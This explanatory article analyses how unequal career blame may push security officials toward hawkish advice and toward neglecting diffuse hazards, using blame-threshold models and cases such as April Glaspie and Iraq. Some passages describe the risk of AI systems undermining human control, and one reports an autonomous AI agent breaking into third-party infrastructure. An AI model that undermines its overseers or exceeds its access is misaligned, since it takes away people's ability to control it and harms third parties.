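# Unequal blame and career incentives for hawkishness in security agencies

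## What the argument claims

Unequal blame is a proposed explanation for why national security agencies readily recommend pressure on rival states but are slow to deal with dangers that have no enemy behind them. The idea is that officials risk their careers by looking soft on a rival but risk very little by neglecting a vague or speculative danger. It may also apply to the danger that advanced AI systems escape human control, since the staff who would advise a government on that danger are largely the ones who advise it on rival states.

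April Glaspie was the US ambassador to Iraq in the summer of 1990, when Saddam Hussein was massing troops near the border with Kuwait. She met him on July 25. According to ADST's *A Bum Rap for April Glaspie* (2016), she had no formal instructions from Washington for the meeting and repeated the existing US policy that countries should settle border disputes peacefully. Iraq invaded on August 2, and critics then blamed her for allowing or even encouraging the invasion. When she testified before a Senate committee the following March, few people doubted that she had followed State Department instructions, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Glaspie Says She Warned Hussein on Kuwait Issue*. But Secretary of State James Baker had not defended her, and she looked like a scapegoat. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1991) said she had been one for eight months, through leaks and innuendo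 from unnamed administration officials.

Her case is an imperfect example because she conveyed a conciliatory policy that others had set, and nobody knows whether a harsher message would have stopped Iraq from invading Kuwait. But she was blamed even though she had apparently followed instructions.

There is no famous example of the other kind of official, so this one is invented. A deputy in a defense department reads a staff paper on a hazard that might do great harm in ten years, or might never. No foreign state is behind it, no office is responsible for it, and the week's meetings are about a rival's missile tests. The deputy files the paper, serves two more years and leaves for a consulting job. Eight years later the harm arrives. By then several people have held the post, each with some reason to wait, and a journalist would have trouble deciding who was at fault. If the argument is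 right, this is why there is no famous example. It also makes the argument hard to check, because the people it describes escape notice.

The reasoning runs in four steps:

1. The people who judge officials punish some mistakes much more heavily than the opposite mistakes. Underrating a rival costs an official more than overrating one.
2. Officials know this, often from watching what happened to a colleague.
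3. Their advice shifts. They recommend more pressure on the rival than they would if only accuracy counted.
4. Hazards without an enemy lose attention, because nobody expects to answer for neglecting them and every hour spent on them comes out of the time for the rival.

The last step does not follow from the others. An official who feared blame for missed disasters in general would have reason to over-prepare for runaway AI as well as for enemy missiles. The same motive leads to neglect only if officials are blamed for misjudging a hostile government but not for ignoring a danger with no one behind it. Raising the alarm about such a danger may even be riskier than ignoring it, since the person who does so can look like a crank.

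The same conclusion also follows from an argument about organized interests. *Alarums and Excursions*, a Cato Institute chapter on why American leaders exaggerate threats, predicts indifferent policy wherever no group has a concentrated interest in responding to a danger. Neither argument makes silence certain. *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg 2025) uses climate change and China as its two examples of American persuasion by fear.

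### Who the officials are and who judges them

The officials work in the defense, intelligence and diplomatic services and on the White House staff, and range from analysts and colonels to ambassadors and deputy secretaries. Their superiors can promote them or leave them undefended, legislators can summon them, and the press can print leaks. Within a year, Glaspie's superiors left her undefended, legislators summoned her, and the press printed leaks about her case. Potential later employers, such as defense contractors, think tanks and incoming administrations, can penalize officials less visibly by not hiring them.

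Senior officials also impose some of the penalties. In Brookings' *The Insiders' Game* (2024), the transcript of a book launch, the political scientist Elizabeth Saunders describes presidents bargaining with elites over war, with promotions and political careers among the stakes. She finds a hawkish bias in American decisions to use force but denies that it comes from a shared warmonger mindset. Democratic presidents, afraid of looking weak, appoint hawks to their administrations and then have to listen to them. She says Republicans worry instead about looking like warmongers. Saunders focuses mainly on the president's political risk, so her account supports the claim of unequal penalties more directly for top officials than for lower-level analysts.

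### The basic terms

Hawkish advice favors pressure or force against a rival state, and dovish advice favors accommodation or cooperation. Psychologists can also use "hawkish" to describe a disposition. In *Hawkish Biases*, Kahneman and Renshon (2009) use it for a propensity toward suspicion, hostility and aggression in a conflict, and toward less trust when a settlement is under discussion. The difference matters here because an official who fears blame may recommend a hawkish policy without being suspicious by disposition.

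A miss is a failure to act on a real danger, and a false alarm is action against a danger that is not real. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, illustrate the trade-off with two forecasters who must tell unstable authoritarian regimes from stable ones. They are equally good at reading the evidence, but both will make errors however hard anyone presses them, because some stable regimes look unstable and some unstable ones look stable. One warns at slight signs and tolerates many false alarms to avoid a single miss, while the other waits for strong signs and tolerates many misses to avoid a single false alarm. Punishing a forecaster for the latest error changes how strong the signs must be before the forecaster warns, but does not improve the forecaster's ability to read them. A run of exaggerated warnings is therefore weak evidence of poor judgment,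 because officials may read a rival well and set the threshold for a warning where an error would hurt them least.

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger or more certain than the evidence warrants, and it need not involve lying. *Alarums and Excursions* gives the example of someone who warns a beginner on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope about avalanches, using stories from the Canadian Rockies that may be true but leaving out the odds. Jane Cramer and A. Trevor Thrall, whose definition appears in the Cato Institute's *High Anxiety*, use as their standard the level of concern that a disinterested observer would think justified. This standard is easier to apply in hindsight. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, could draw on postwar revelations that President George W. Bush and his top officials had wanted regime change in Iraq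 from early 2001. His case also shows that inflation can start with leaders who want a particular policy, with no frightened subordinate involved.

A diffuse hazard has no hostile actor behind it, no clear date and no single office responsible for it. The most important example here is loss of control of AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, define it as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend, makes this more likely. Bengio and colleagues write that the worst scenarios would require AI systems that are able to undermine human control, are inclined to do so, and are deployed where they have the opportunity. Experts disagree sharply about how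 likely this is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

It is now fair to ask how diffuse the hazard still is. Bengio and colleagues drew on evidence published before December 2025. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, just after its survey closed, an autonomous AI agent broke into third-party infrastructure in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. A break-in is far less serious than irrecoverable loss of control, but this one has a date and named companies, which makes blame easier to assign.

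### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who make this argument often treat three claims as one, though each could be true even if the next is false: that blame is unequal, that unequal blame changes what officials do, and that it explains why security agencies neglect AI risk.

Tetlock and Mellers describe something closer to "accountability ping-pong" than to unequal blame. Critics attacked the US intelligence agencies for failing to piece together the evidence before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then for reading too much into the evidence about Iraqi weapons. An agency criticized for both kinds of error lowers its threshold for warnings after a miss and raises it again after a false alarm. It may also learn to obscure its track record to give critics fewer targets. Blame could still be unequal in individual careers, or on the particular subject of rival states, but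 the pattern across agencies does not establish that it is.

Even if blame is unequal, it may not change what officials advise. They might ignore it, out of principle or because their jobs are secure, and the hawkish ones may already have been hawkish when they joined. Blame could also work by selection. If agencies push out their doves, the average advice becomes more hawkish even though no one who remains has changed their advice. Unequal blame would still have caused that shift, but helping the remaining officials withstand pressure would do little to reverse it.

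The claim about AI needs the most evidence, because it requires showing both that agencies neglect the risk and that fear for careers is the reason. The foreword to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), the full report of the practitioner survey, describes a gap between what practitioners judge and what their institutions do. Fear of blame would produce such a gap, but so would a shortage of money or legal authority.

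Theorists can show that unequal blame would distort advice if officials cared enough about their careers, but not how much it actually does. Experiments provide the cleanest evidence of cause because researchers can vary the blame and hold everything else constant, but nobody loses a job over an answer in a study. Even a very large sample of real officials does not remove this problem. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, but cautions that they measure intuition rather than the judgments officials make on the job.

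Motive is easier to see in archives, where a historian can sometimes compare an official's private writing with that official's recommendations. Public appearances are poor evidence of motive. When President Obama announced a troop surge in Afghanistan in December 2009, his whole national security team sat in the front row in support, though Saunders points out that they had disagreed widely beforehand. But archives can also be incomplete, because an official who kept quiet out of fear may have left no written record.

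Official inquiries are odd evidence, because a commission that investigates a failure also helps assign blame for it. Its report is therefore a good record of who was blamed, but a much weaker guide to whether the original judgment was bad. People who know how events turned out exaggerate how foreseeable they were, and they tend to judge a decision by its result; Tetlock and Mellers list both habits among the reasons the blame game is so hard to stop. Career records cover many more people than inquiries do and show who rose and who left, but a promotion board may have passed over a dovish official for lack of ability. Surveys can reveal beliefs that appear in no file, but they probably don't reveal fear, since few people describe themselves as timid, even anonymously.

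### Rival explanations

Four other accounts could explain much of the same behavior.

The most charitable explanation for an official waiting to act on AI is honest uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting can leave society exposed. A conscientious official facing this dilemma might reasonably wait.

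Shared psychological bias would make officials hawkish even if no one blamed them. Kahneman and Renshon argue that almost all the biases psychologists have recently documented favor hawkish choices in a conflict. One of these biases is the tendency to attribute an adversary's hostile acts to its character and its friendly acts to circumstances.

Officials may also lack the expertise to assess a danger like misalignment. According to the foreword to the practitioner survey, the US government has no dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems.

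Officials may instead be following orders from elected leaders. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* opens with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum's statement that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". That leaves a subordinate little doubt about priorities. The think tank CNAS (2025) also saw a clear commitment to American AI dominance from the Trump administration, though it listed loss of control among the dangers that demand attention.

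If bias rather than fear of blame causes threat inflation, people with nothing to lose should make the same errors, and Friedman has some evidence that they do. The officials in his study answered classroom surveys in return for private feedback on their biases. When they gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true 58 percent of the time. They were especially prone to false positives, and about as overconfident as members of the public recruited online. These results are hard to explain if all threat inflation comes from fear of blame.

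Cognitive bias explains the neglect of AI less well than it explains hawkishness. Kahneman and Renshon admit that they cannot prove a bias caused any given decision. They also write about adversaries, so one would have to stretch their remarks on unrealistic optimism and the illusion of control to cover a hazard that involves no adversary. Lack of expertise fits the neglect of AI well but does little to explain hawkishness toward states that officials have studied for decades. If officials are following orders, their advice should change when the administration does. If they are honestly uncertain, they should say the same things in private as in public. If they fear blame, their private and public views should differ, and the difference should shrink once they retire.

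## How unequal blame changes an official's choice

The theory of blame avoidance comes from the study of elected politicians rather than security staffs. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He attributed this to negativity bias, meaning that voters are more sensitive to losses, and even to possible losses, than to gains. Politicians who expect such a reaction keep awkward questions off the agenda, look for scapegoats, leave decisions to others, or abandon their position for a more popular one. They even give up discretion that could have earned them credit. For example, when legislators link benefits to inflation, they lose the chance to announce an increase but avoid a vote in which they might have to refuse one.

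Writing for Brookings in 2013, Weaver argued that polarization, competitive national elections and tight budgets had made politicians even keener to attack one another. He saw handing decisions to unelected bodies as one of several ways around the resulting deadlock, all of which had drawbacks. His theory is about domestic politics, but it would carry over easily to security agencies. In his terms, an official who goes along with a hawkish consensus is jumping on the bandwagon, and one who files away a paper on a speculative hazard is limiting the agenda.

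In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood sorts ways of avoiding blame by what the official tries to change. Presentational strategies use excuses and justifications to change the public argument. Agency strategies change who is responsible, usually by delegating a decision or spreading it among many people. Policy strategies change the decision itself, so that officials follow whatever rule or routine leaves them least exposed to blame.

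Hinterleitner and Sager (2016), in *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance*, distinguish what officials do before an awkward event becomes a public controversy from what they do afterwards. A controversy may blow over or end in a resignation, a demotion or a ruined reputation. Before anyone has noticed the event, officials use policy and agency strategies to keep it off the agenda and to prepare a defence in case they fail. Those who decide on early parole for dangerous criminals, for example, often get an expert commission to support their decisions. Once the controversy is public, a sudden delegation of responsibility convinces nobody, so officials turn to presentational strategies, such as justifying what they did, launching an inquiry or demoting a subordinate. According to *Blame Games in the Political Sphere*, incumbents have a lot to lose and little to win at that stage.

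An official who delegates a decision to avoid blame in advance can't claim credit when it goes well. Hinterleitner and Sager therefore expect officials to make the most effort to avoid blame this way in policy fields that are politically charged and prone to crises, and national security is surely one of them. This early, quiet blame avoidance is very hard to study, because when it works there is no controversy to examine, and a muddled division of responsibility may have existed long before any official found it useful.

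### Officials who never face voters

Most security officials are appointed, and voters cannot remove them. *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini 2007) models how this changes incentives for people at the top. Politicians in the model want to win reelection, so they gain nothing from improving results beyond the threshold voters require. Bureaucrats have "career concerns" and want peers and possible future employers to think they are talented, so every improvement in results helps them. Alesina and Tabellini think this motive may matter much less for lower-ranking officials, who have secure jobs and rise by seniority.

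Some evidence suggests that politicians and bureaucrats behave differently. Enikolopov (2010), in *Politicians, Bureaucrats and Targeted Redistribution*, found that US local governments with elected chief executives had significantly more full-time employees, and that the gap grew in election years. This evidence concerns patronage jobs, which are very different from advice on a rival state.

Career concerns alone do not make blame unequal. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, a good surprise raises an official's reputation as much as an equally bad one lowers it. The inequality probably comes from what the people judging the official get to see. Alesina and Tabellini's best example of a bureaucrat is a central banker, who has a clear mandate to keep inflation low. Intelligence analysts have no comparable measure of their performance. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as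 a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, argues that without a scorecard of everyday forecasts, people will judge intelligence agencies by a few spectacular events, most of them failures. The agencies get no credit when the United States refrains from invading a country without forbidden weapons.

Appointed officials also have elected superiors who may need a scapegoat. As Hinterleitner and Sager note, a minister in trouble depends heavily on the head of government, who may decide that sacrificing the minister is good for the government's popularity. Glaspie was in a similar position when Baker did not defend her. In *Negative media reporting and its effects on performance information use*, Lindermüller, Sohn and Hirsch (2021) review earlier research and give lost autonomy and damaged career prospects as the main reasons appointed managers would fear blame.

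### When to recommend firmness

A simple model shows how much difference unequal blame could make. All the numbers in it are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities.

Suppose an official must recommend either firmness or accommodation toward a rival, and honestly puts the chance that the rival is hostile at *p*. Accommodating a hostile rival brings blame *Bs*, for misplaced softness. Being firm with a harmless one brings blame *Bh*, for needless firmness. The right choice brings no blame. The expected blame for accommodation is then *p* × *Bs*, and the expected blame for firmness is (1 − *p*) × *Bh*. An official who cares only about blame recommends firmness when

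*p* × *Bs* > (1 − *p*) × *Bh*

which is the same as

*p* > *Bh* / (*Bh* + *Bs*).

If both mistakes bring equal blame, the threshold is 0.5, and the official recommends firmness when the rival is more likely hostile than not. If *Bs* is 9 and *Bh* is 1, the threshold drops to 0.1. If a rival then has a 30 percent chance of being hostile, the expected blame is 2.7 for accommodation and 0.7 for firmness, so the official recommends firmness even though the rival is probably harmless.

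This official has read the rival correctly. Unequal blame changes the threshold for recommending firmness without changing *p*, whereas the overconfidence that Friedman found in his surveys would be an error in *p*. The change in threshold affects advice only when *p* is between 0.1 and 0.5. An official who is 90 percent sure of an attack would recommend firmness under either threshold, so a study of openly hostile rivals would find no effect of blame on advice even if blame were very unequal.

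*Bs* and *Bh* should include the chance that anyone notices the mistake. An attack exposes misplaced softness at once, but needless firmness usually stays hidden, because nobody sees how the rival would have behaved if left alone, and pressure may provoke hostility that then seems to justify it. The false alarm about Iraqi weapons was discovered only because the United States invaded and searched for them.

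The formula is a simple case of signal detection theory. The theory's usual measure of accuracy, *d′*, is the difference between the hit rate and the false alarm rate after both are converted into standard deviations. Suppose that half of all rivals are hostile, that *d′* is 1 and that the evidence follows the usual bell curves. With a threshold of 0.5, an official is firm with 69 percent of the hostile rivals and 31 percent of the harmless ones. With a threshold of 0.1, the evidence hardly affects the advice, because the official is firm with more than 99 percent of the hostile rivals and about 96 percent of the harmless ones.

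In many experiments, people have moved their thresholds when the relative penalties for misses and false alarms changed. McClelland infers that intelligence analysts do too, and thinks that different groups of analysts have learned opposite lessons. Terrorism analysts learned that missing an attack is much worse for them than raising many false alarms. Analysts who warn about weapons programs learned from Iraq to fear being accused of exaggerating. If *Bs* is 1 and *Bh* is 3 for them, their threshold is 0.75, and they will understate some dangers that are more likely real than not. So the model predicts that security officials lean away from whichever mistake their own judges punish more, not that they are hawkish in general.

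The politics of the people who assign blame also matter. Tetlock and Mellers write that the blame game pushes agencies to defend their past judgments and to give policymakers the answers they want. Under a president who wants a settlement with the rival, the pressure to give welcome answers would make advice more dovish.

Officials can also avoid the choice by being vague. National Intelligence Estimates have included a standard page with a scale of probability words, from "remote" to "almost certainly". McClelland searched several years of unclassified Estimates and found that the drafters seldom used these words and wrote "could" much more often. A warning that a rival "could" attack is correct whatever the rival does. The drafters may have wanted to avoid false precision, but an official who feared blame would write the same way.

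### When to act on a hazard with no enemy

For a diffuse hazard the calculation is different. Let *q* be the chance that disaster strikes during the official's tenure, *a* the chance that someone traces it to that official, and *D* the blame if they do. Let *K* be the personal cost of acting, which includes staff time, quarrels over budgets and turf, and the risk of looking like a crank. If the precaution would certainly work, it pays the official only when

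*q* × *a* × *D* > *K*.

Suppose *D* is 9, which makes the blame for a disaster equal to the blame for misplaced softness. If *q* is 0.05 and *a* is 0.2, the left side is 0.09. The official will then act only if the burden of acting is very small, less than about a tenth of the blame for needless firmness.

Some precautions, such as an agreement with a rival to slow down a dangerous line of research, also look soft on that rival. The official then risks blame for softness too, which raises *K* by *p* × *Bs*. At *p* = 0.3 the increase is 2.7, thirty times what the official stands to gain. (If the precaution also spared the official the blame for needless firmness, the increase would be 2.0, which would not change any answer below.) The table sets *K* at 0.5 for an ordinary precaution and 3.2 for one that looks soft.

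| Chance of disaster during tenure (*q*) | Chance of tracing it to the official (*a*) | *q* × *a* × *D*, with *D* = 9 | Worth acting if *K* = 0.5? | Worth acting if *K* = 3.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.09 | No | No |
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.45 | No | No |
| 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.54 | Yes | No |
| 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.54 | Yes | No |
| 0.50 | 0.8 | 3.60 | Yes | Yes |

If *q* stays at 0.05, making one official fully answerable does not reverse the choice. At the precaution's ordinary cost, the choice reverses if *q* rises sixfold, or if *q* doubles and *a* triples. If the precaution looks soft on a rival, *q* × *a* must exceed about 0.36 to reverse the choice. When *a* is 0.2, even a certain disaster would not be enough, because the expected blame would be only 1.8.

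Short tenures keep *q* low even when the danger to the country is large. If the chance of disaster is 2.5 percent a year, the country faces a chance of about 40 percent over twenty years. But if each official serves for only two years, each has reason to worry only about the roughly 5 percent chance of a disaster during their own term.

Hinterleitner and Sager explain why *a* would be low. The public blames someone only when it sees both a loss and a person responsible for it, and responsibility is hard to identify when many agencies and companies were involved. They also follow Weaver in arguing that officials who involve themselves directly in an issue are easier to hold liable. An official who takes up a neglected hazard and fails to prevent the disaster may therefore get more blame than the colleagues who ignored it. The formula omits this risk, so it probably makes precaution look more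 attractive than it is.

Precaution may also earn credit, which would lower *K*. Research on voters is divided about this. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a formal model in which fully rational voters know that incumbents spend too little on preventing disasters but still reelect them at very high rates. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2025) reports strong public support for prevention and for candidates who pursue it, even among the groups most opposed. If that is right, politicians have more to gain from precaution than they do in the model. This is less clear for a deputy assistant secretary, whom few voters will ever hear of.

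### Telling distortion from prudence

Unequal blame may lead officials to give the advice that best serves the public. If missing an attack does nine times as much harm as a needless alert, an official who thought only of the public would also recommend firmness at *p* = 0.1. The right threshold is *Hh* / (*Hh* + *Hs*), the same formula as before with harm in place of blame, where *Hh* is the harm done by needless firmness and *Hs* the harm done by misplaced softness. Blame distorts advice only if its ratio differs from the ratio of harms, so a low threshold is not evidence of distortion. McClelland also mentions the military habit of planning for the worst case, which would lower the threshold even in an agency that never punished anyone.

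This is a good objection when the two harms differ greatly in size. Often they don't, because needless firmness can end in a war, as it did in Iraq. People will also disagree about the size of both harms, so it is rarely possible to compare the ratios directly.

A better test is to look for cases in which the blame changed and the danger did not. McClelland's account of two American warships nearly fits. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles into the USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship's crew had tracked the jet but had not considered it hostile. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board. McClelland thinks the attack on the Stark probably made commanders in the Gulf readier to risk a false alarm. But they also learned from it that an aircraft that seemed harmless could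 kill a crew, which is a good reason to raise *p*. To show that fear of blame influenced commanders, one would have to find others who knew just as much about the danger but had less to fear from an inquiry.

Tetlock and Mellers want agencies to measure the accuracy of probability estimates separately from judgments about which error is worse. Suppose a president, because a miss would do more harm than a false alarm, has decided to be firm with any rival whose chance of being hostile is above 10 percent. An analyst privately thinks the chance is 5 percent but reports 20 percent to be safe. The president then acts firmly, though the policy would not have called for it had the analyst reported the real estimate. Such a report is a distortion however much worse a miss would be, and an agency could detect it by checking whether events to which its analysts give a 20 percent chance happen about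 20 percent of the time.

Prudence is a much weaker defense for neglecting diffuse hazards. The public's interest in a precaution depends on the chance of disaster, the harm it would do and the cost of the precaution. It does not depend on whether the disaster comes before the official leaves or whether a journalist could work out who was at fault, so it has no term corresponding to *a*. An official may still be right to neglect a hazard that is very unlikely or very expensive to prevent, or to wait for better evidence, but then a longer tenure or a clearer assignment of responsibility would not change the official's advice.

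### Officials who care about the outcome

Most officials also care about the harm their mistakes do, which the formula has so far left out. Alesina and Tabellini leave out intrinsic motivation too, though they cite other economists who build their models around it. The formula can include it by adding to the blame for each mistake a weight for how much the official cares about the harm. Suppose the two mistakes do equal harm and the official gives each a weight of 10. With *Bs* at 9 and *Bh* at 1, the threshold becomes 11/30, or about 0.37, which is much closer to the correct 0.5 than to the 0.1 that results from blame alone.

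The severity of the penalties now matters as well as their ratio. Multiplying both penalties by ten would not affect an official who cared only about blame, because the ratio would stay the same. For an official who also cares about the outcome, penalties of 90 and 10 would lower the threshold to about 0.17. Punishing both mistakes more harshly, in the same proportion, would therefore make this official's advice worse.

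Concern for the outcome could give officials even more reason to act on diffuse hazards, since conscientious officials also care about disasters that happen after they leave office. If an official gives a weight of 10 to the disaster with a 40 percent chance of happening over twenty years, preventing it is worth 4. That is enough to justify a precaution that looks soft on a rival and carries a burden of 3.2. But this assumes that one official's effort would remove the whole danger. If the official sees only a one in ten chance of making a difference, the value falls to 0.4, which is less than the ordinary burden of 0.5. Such an official might well neglect the hazard mainly because the effort seems futile.

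## Agency interests and the theory of threat inflation

An official who wanted to address a diffuse hazard would still need staff, money and legal authority, which belong to an agency. Scholars of bureaucratic politics study how an agency's mission, budget and turf affect what its people notice and recommend. These interests could lead officials to give hawkish advice and neglect some hazards even if none of them feared for their careers.

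### What an agency takes to be its job

In a 1969 article on the Cuban missile crisis and again in *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison proposed two alternatives to treating a government as one rational actor. In his Model II, a government splits each problem among specialized organizations, which handle their parts by routine. In Model III, policy results from bargaining among the officials who head those organizations, and their positions depend on the offices they hold, so a defense secretary would be expected to argue for force and a secretary of state for talks.

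In *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974), Morton Halperin, who had worked in the Pentagon and on the National Security Council staff, described what the organizations want. Each has an "essence", meaning the dominant group's view of what its missions and capabilities should be. Air Force officers saw theirs as flying combat aircraft, so they gave low priority to carrying the Army's troops. Officials fight for functions close to the essence and are indifferent to the rest. They will often accept a smaller budget if they can control how to spend it.

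James Q. Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989) explains why an agency may refuse work. J. Edgar Hoover long kept the FBI out of narcotics cases because he feared drug money would corrupt his agents. In Wilson's account, executives who want autonomy avoid tasks far from their core mission, joint ventures with other agencies, and tasks that make powerful enemies. If they have to accept such a task, they tend to give it few resources.

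Loss of control of AI looks unattractive by all these criteria. It gives an intelligence agency no enemy forces to count, it requires cooperation among several agencies, and precautions could anger companies that the Pentagon wants as suppliers. The theory predicts that most security agencies will ignore the hazard or take up only the part that resembles their existing work, such as foreign spies stealing AI models. It also suggests a way to distinguish agency interest from fear of blame. If interest is the cause, a protected budget and a clear mission should change an agency's behavior even when nobody expects to be blamed for a disaster.

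An agency's interests can also differ from those of its staff. In a 2026 roundtable on Saunders's work, the former CIA analyst Mathew Burrows recalls a senior diplomat's complaint that Congress cuts the State Department's funding when the department fails but gives the CIA more money after every intelligence failure. The complaint is anecdotal, but if it is even partly right, a missed attack can ruin an analyst's career and still bring the agency more money.

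### Who exaggerates threats

Kaufmann's account of threat inflation focuses on the White House. He asks why open debate, which should expose weak arguments for war in a democracy, failed to do so before the invasion of Iraq. He argues that this was mainly because the White House controlled the intelligence and could choose what to release. He adds that presidents have an authority on foreign policy that their critics lack, and that after September 11 neither the press nor the opposition party challenged the administration effectively.

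The Cato Institute chapter *Alarums and Excursions* gives the agencies a larger role. The American system spreads power among so many committees and offices that someone can block almost any change. People who want a new policy therefore warn of danger to bring the public into the fight. This rarely works, so they make their warnings more alarming. Agencies also exaggerate to defend what they already have, and may do so more as the original danger fades. Few outsiders can correct them because information about foreign missiles is expensive to collect. A rival agency can sometimes correct them, for instance when the Air Force expects the Army's expansion to come out of its own budget.

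In the chapter's theory, a government's response to a danger depends on who gains from it and who pays for it. The response will be expensive and aggressive if the gains go to a few organizations while all taxpayers share the costs. When a few bear the costs and everyone shares the gains, there may be little response. This second case probably describes precautions against runaway AI, since the costs would fall largely on a handful of companies. If so, those companies would have the motive and the money to defend the neglect, which is a harder problem than indifference.

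The chapter's argument is also compatible with fear of blame as a motive. New political leaders grow up hearing constant alarm and learn to repeat it, either because they believe it or because it seems politically safe. Organized interests could thus have created a hawkish consensus that later officials don't challenge because they fear blame.

In a chapter of Thrall and Cramer's collection, *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear* (2009), Ronald Krebs and Jennifer Lobasz argue that the Bush administration's account of September 11 left leading Democrats with no publicly acceptable argument against war in Iraq. Their explanation depends on neither budgets nor control of intelligence. Under Kaufmann's theory, the remedy is independent access to intelligence, and under the Cato chapter's, it is groups with a stake in restraint. If Krebs and Lobasz are right, critics have to offer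 a different account of events before the official one becomes widely accepted.

Randall Schweller's *Unanswered Threats* (2006) challenges all of these theories because it is about states that underreact to real dangers. Britain and France were slow to balance against Nazi Germany. Schweller blames divided elites, divided societies and governments too weak to demand sacrifices. The Cato chapter partly answers this challenge by arguing that Americans can tolerate exaggerated threats because their country is rich and secure, and even a failed war does most of them little harm. Rearmament was a much heavier burden for Europeans in the 1930s. This answer defends the theory only for the United States and perhaps a few states like it.

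### Why dovish leaders bring in hawks

In Saunders's *The Insiders' Game*, presidents bargain with elites, namely legislators, military leaders and senior civilian officials. Karlin (2026), in *Shaping National Security Decisions*, describes these groups' leverage as the power to withhold resources or to damage a leader with what they say. A dovish president who wants their support has to give them something, such as a senior post or more troops. At the Brookings launch of *The Insiders' Game*, Saunders noted that many presidents had entered or continued wars they did not expect to win. Bargaining with elites can explain those decisions, while misjudgment of the enemy cannot.

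In the Democracy Paradox interview *The Last Episode* (2024), Saunders argues that Republican presidents' fear of looking like warmongers does not offset Democrats' fear of looking weak, because Republicans can more easily follow their own preferences.

Barack Obama's 2009 decision on Afghanistan is one of Saunders's cases. The military wanted a counterinsurgency campaign, while Vice President Joe Biden wanted a narrower effort against terrorists. Obama sent 30,000 more soldiers but announced when they would start to leave. According to Karlin, Obama gave up his preferred approach because he thought the strategy needed the security establishment's support. Burrows finds this puzzling, since Democrats controlled both houses of Congress and could pass health-care reform without Republican votes. Burrows takes Saunders's answer to be that Obama mainly wanted to keep his team together, especially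 Robert Gates, the hawkish defense secretary he had retained from the Bush administration.

Saunders also reads the 2002 vote on Iraq as a bargain rather than a sign of consensus. She told Democracy Paradox that Richard Gephardt, the House Democratic leader, had opposed the 1991 Gulf War but wanted to run for president. He made a deal with Bush while Democratic senators were still trying to negotiate limits. Senator Max Cleland, who had lost three limbs in Vietnam, also voted for the war, but his Republican opponent still attacked him as unpatriotic. Democrats who voted for the war could therefore still be blamed, though the vote may have reduced that risk.

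The Cuban missile crisis, which Burrows says Saunders mostly ignores, is an important exception. John F. Kennedy rejected advice to bomb the missile sites and agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, but he kept the deal secret because he feared how Congress and the public would react. So fear of blame affected what he disclosed more than what he did. Burrows adds that the old party pattern no longer fits China policy, where Republicans and Democrats compete to be harsher.

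Saunders describes presidents who accept hawkish advisers under pressure, but *Foreign Policy Appointments* (Malis 2023) shows why a leader might choose one freely. In its formal model, a leader appoints an adviser whose bias is publicly known, and a foreign state then decides whether to provoke the leader, who may or may not retaliate. A hawkish adviser's private advice makes retaliation more likely, which discourages provocation, but only if the leader will still want to follow that advice once a crisis begins. The adviser can also be politically independent, and so willing to tell voters when the leader has acted against their interests. The threat of exposure pushes a dovish leader toward force and a hawkish leader away from it, so it improves deterrence only for dovish leaders.

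Despite these benefits, the leader may respond to the crisis in ways voters would not want, or voters may find it harder to judge the leader. Even so, neither kind of leader in the model generally chooses an adviser with a dovish bias. Malis then looked at cabinets in 51 democracies from 1966 to 2018. Leaders of dovish parties appointed hawkish defense ministers more often than leaders of hawkish parties appointed dovish ones, and they more often chose ministers from outside their own party. The data are descriptive and fit other explanations, including Saunders's, but they show how doves could become scarce in senior jobs without anyone punishing them.

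### What advisers told presidents

Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that Allison had underrated the influence of the president, who chooses the main advisers and decides which of them to listen to. A defense secretary may sound hawkish because the president wanted a hawk. Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond returned to this objection in 1992 and asked why presidents would bargain with people they can give orders to or dismiss. One possible answer, from Malis's model, is that advisers with no formal power can still influence a leader who needs their information.

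Bendor and Hammond also complained that Model III was too complicated to yield clear predictions, an objection that is harder to answer. Schub (2022) notes in *Informing the Leader* that scholars have used the State Department's interests to explain even Hillary Clinton's hawkish positions as secretary of state. If scholars can define an agency's interest as whatever explains its latest recommendation, no evidence could count against the theory.

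Schub therefore tested a falsifiable version of the theory, that civilians at the Defense Department recommend more aggressive policies than civilians at the State Department. The test covered 61 occasions from the Eisenhower to the Carter administration when presidents considered using force. Defense took the more aggressive position in 30 percent of them, State did in 25 percent, and there was no real difference in the rest. The gap between 30 and 25 percent could easily be due to chance. Individuals also switched sides. In 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird approved of bombing Cambodia and Secretary of State William Rogers opposed it, but three years later Rogers accepted B-52 strikes on industrial sites around Hanoi and Haiphong while Laird opposed them.

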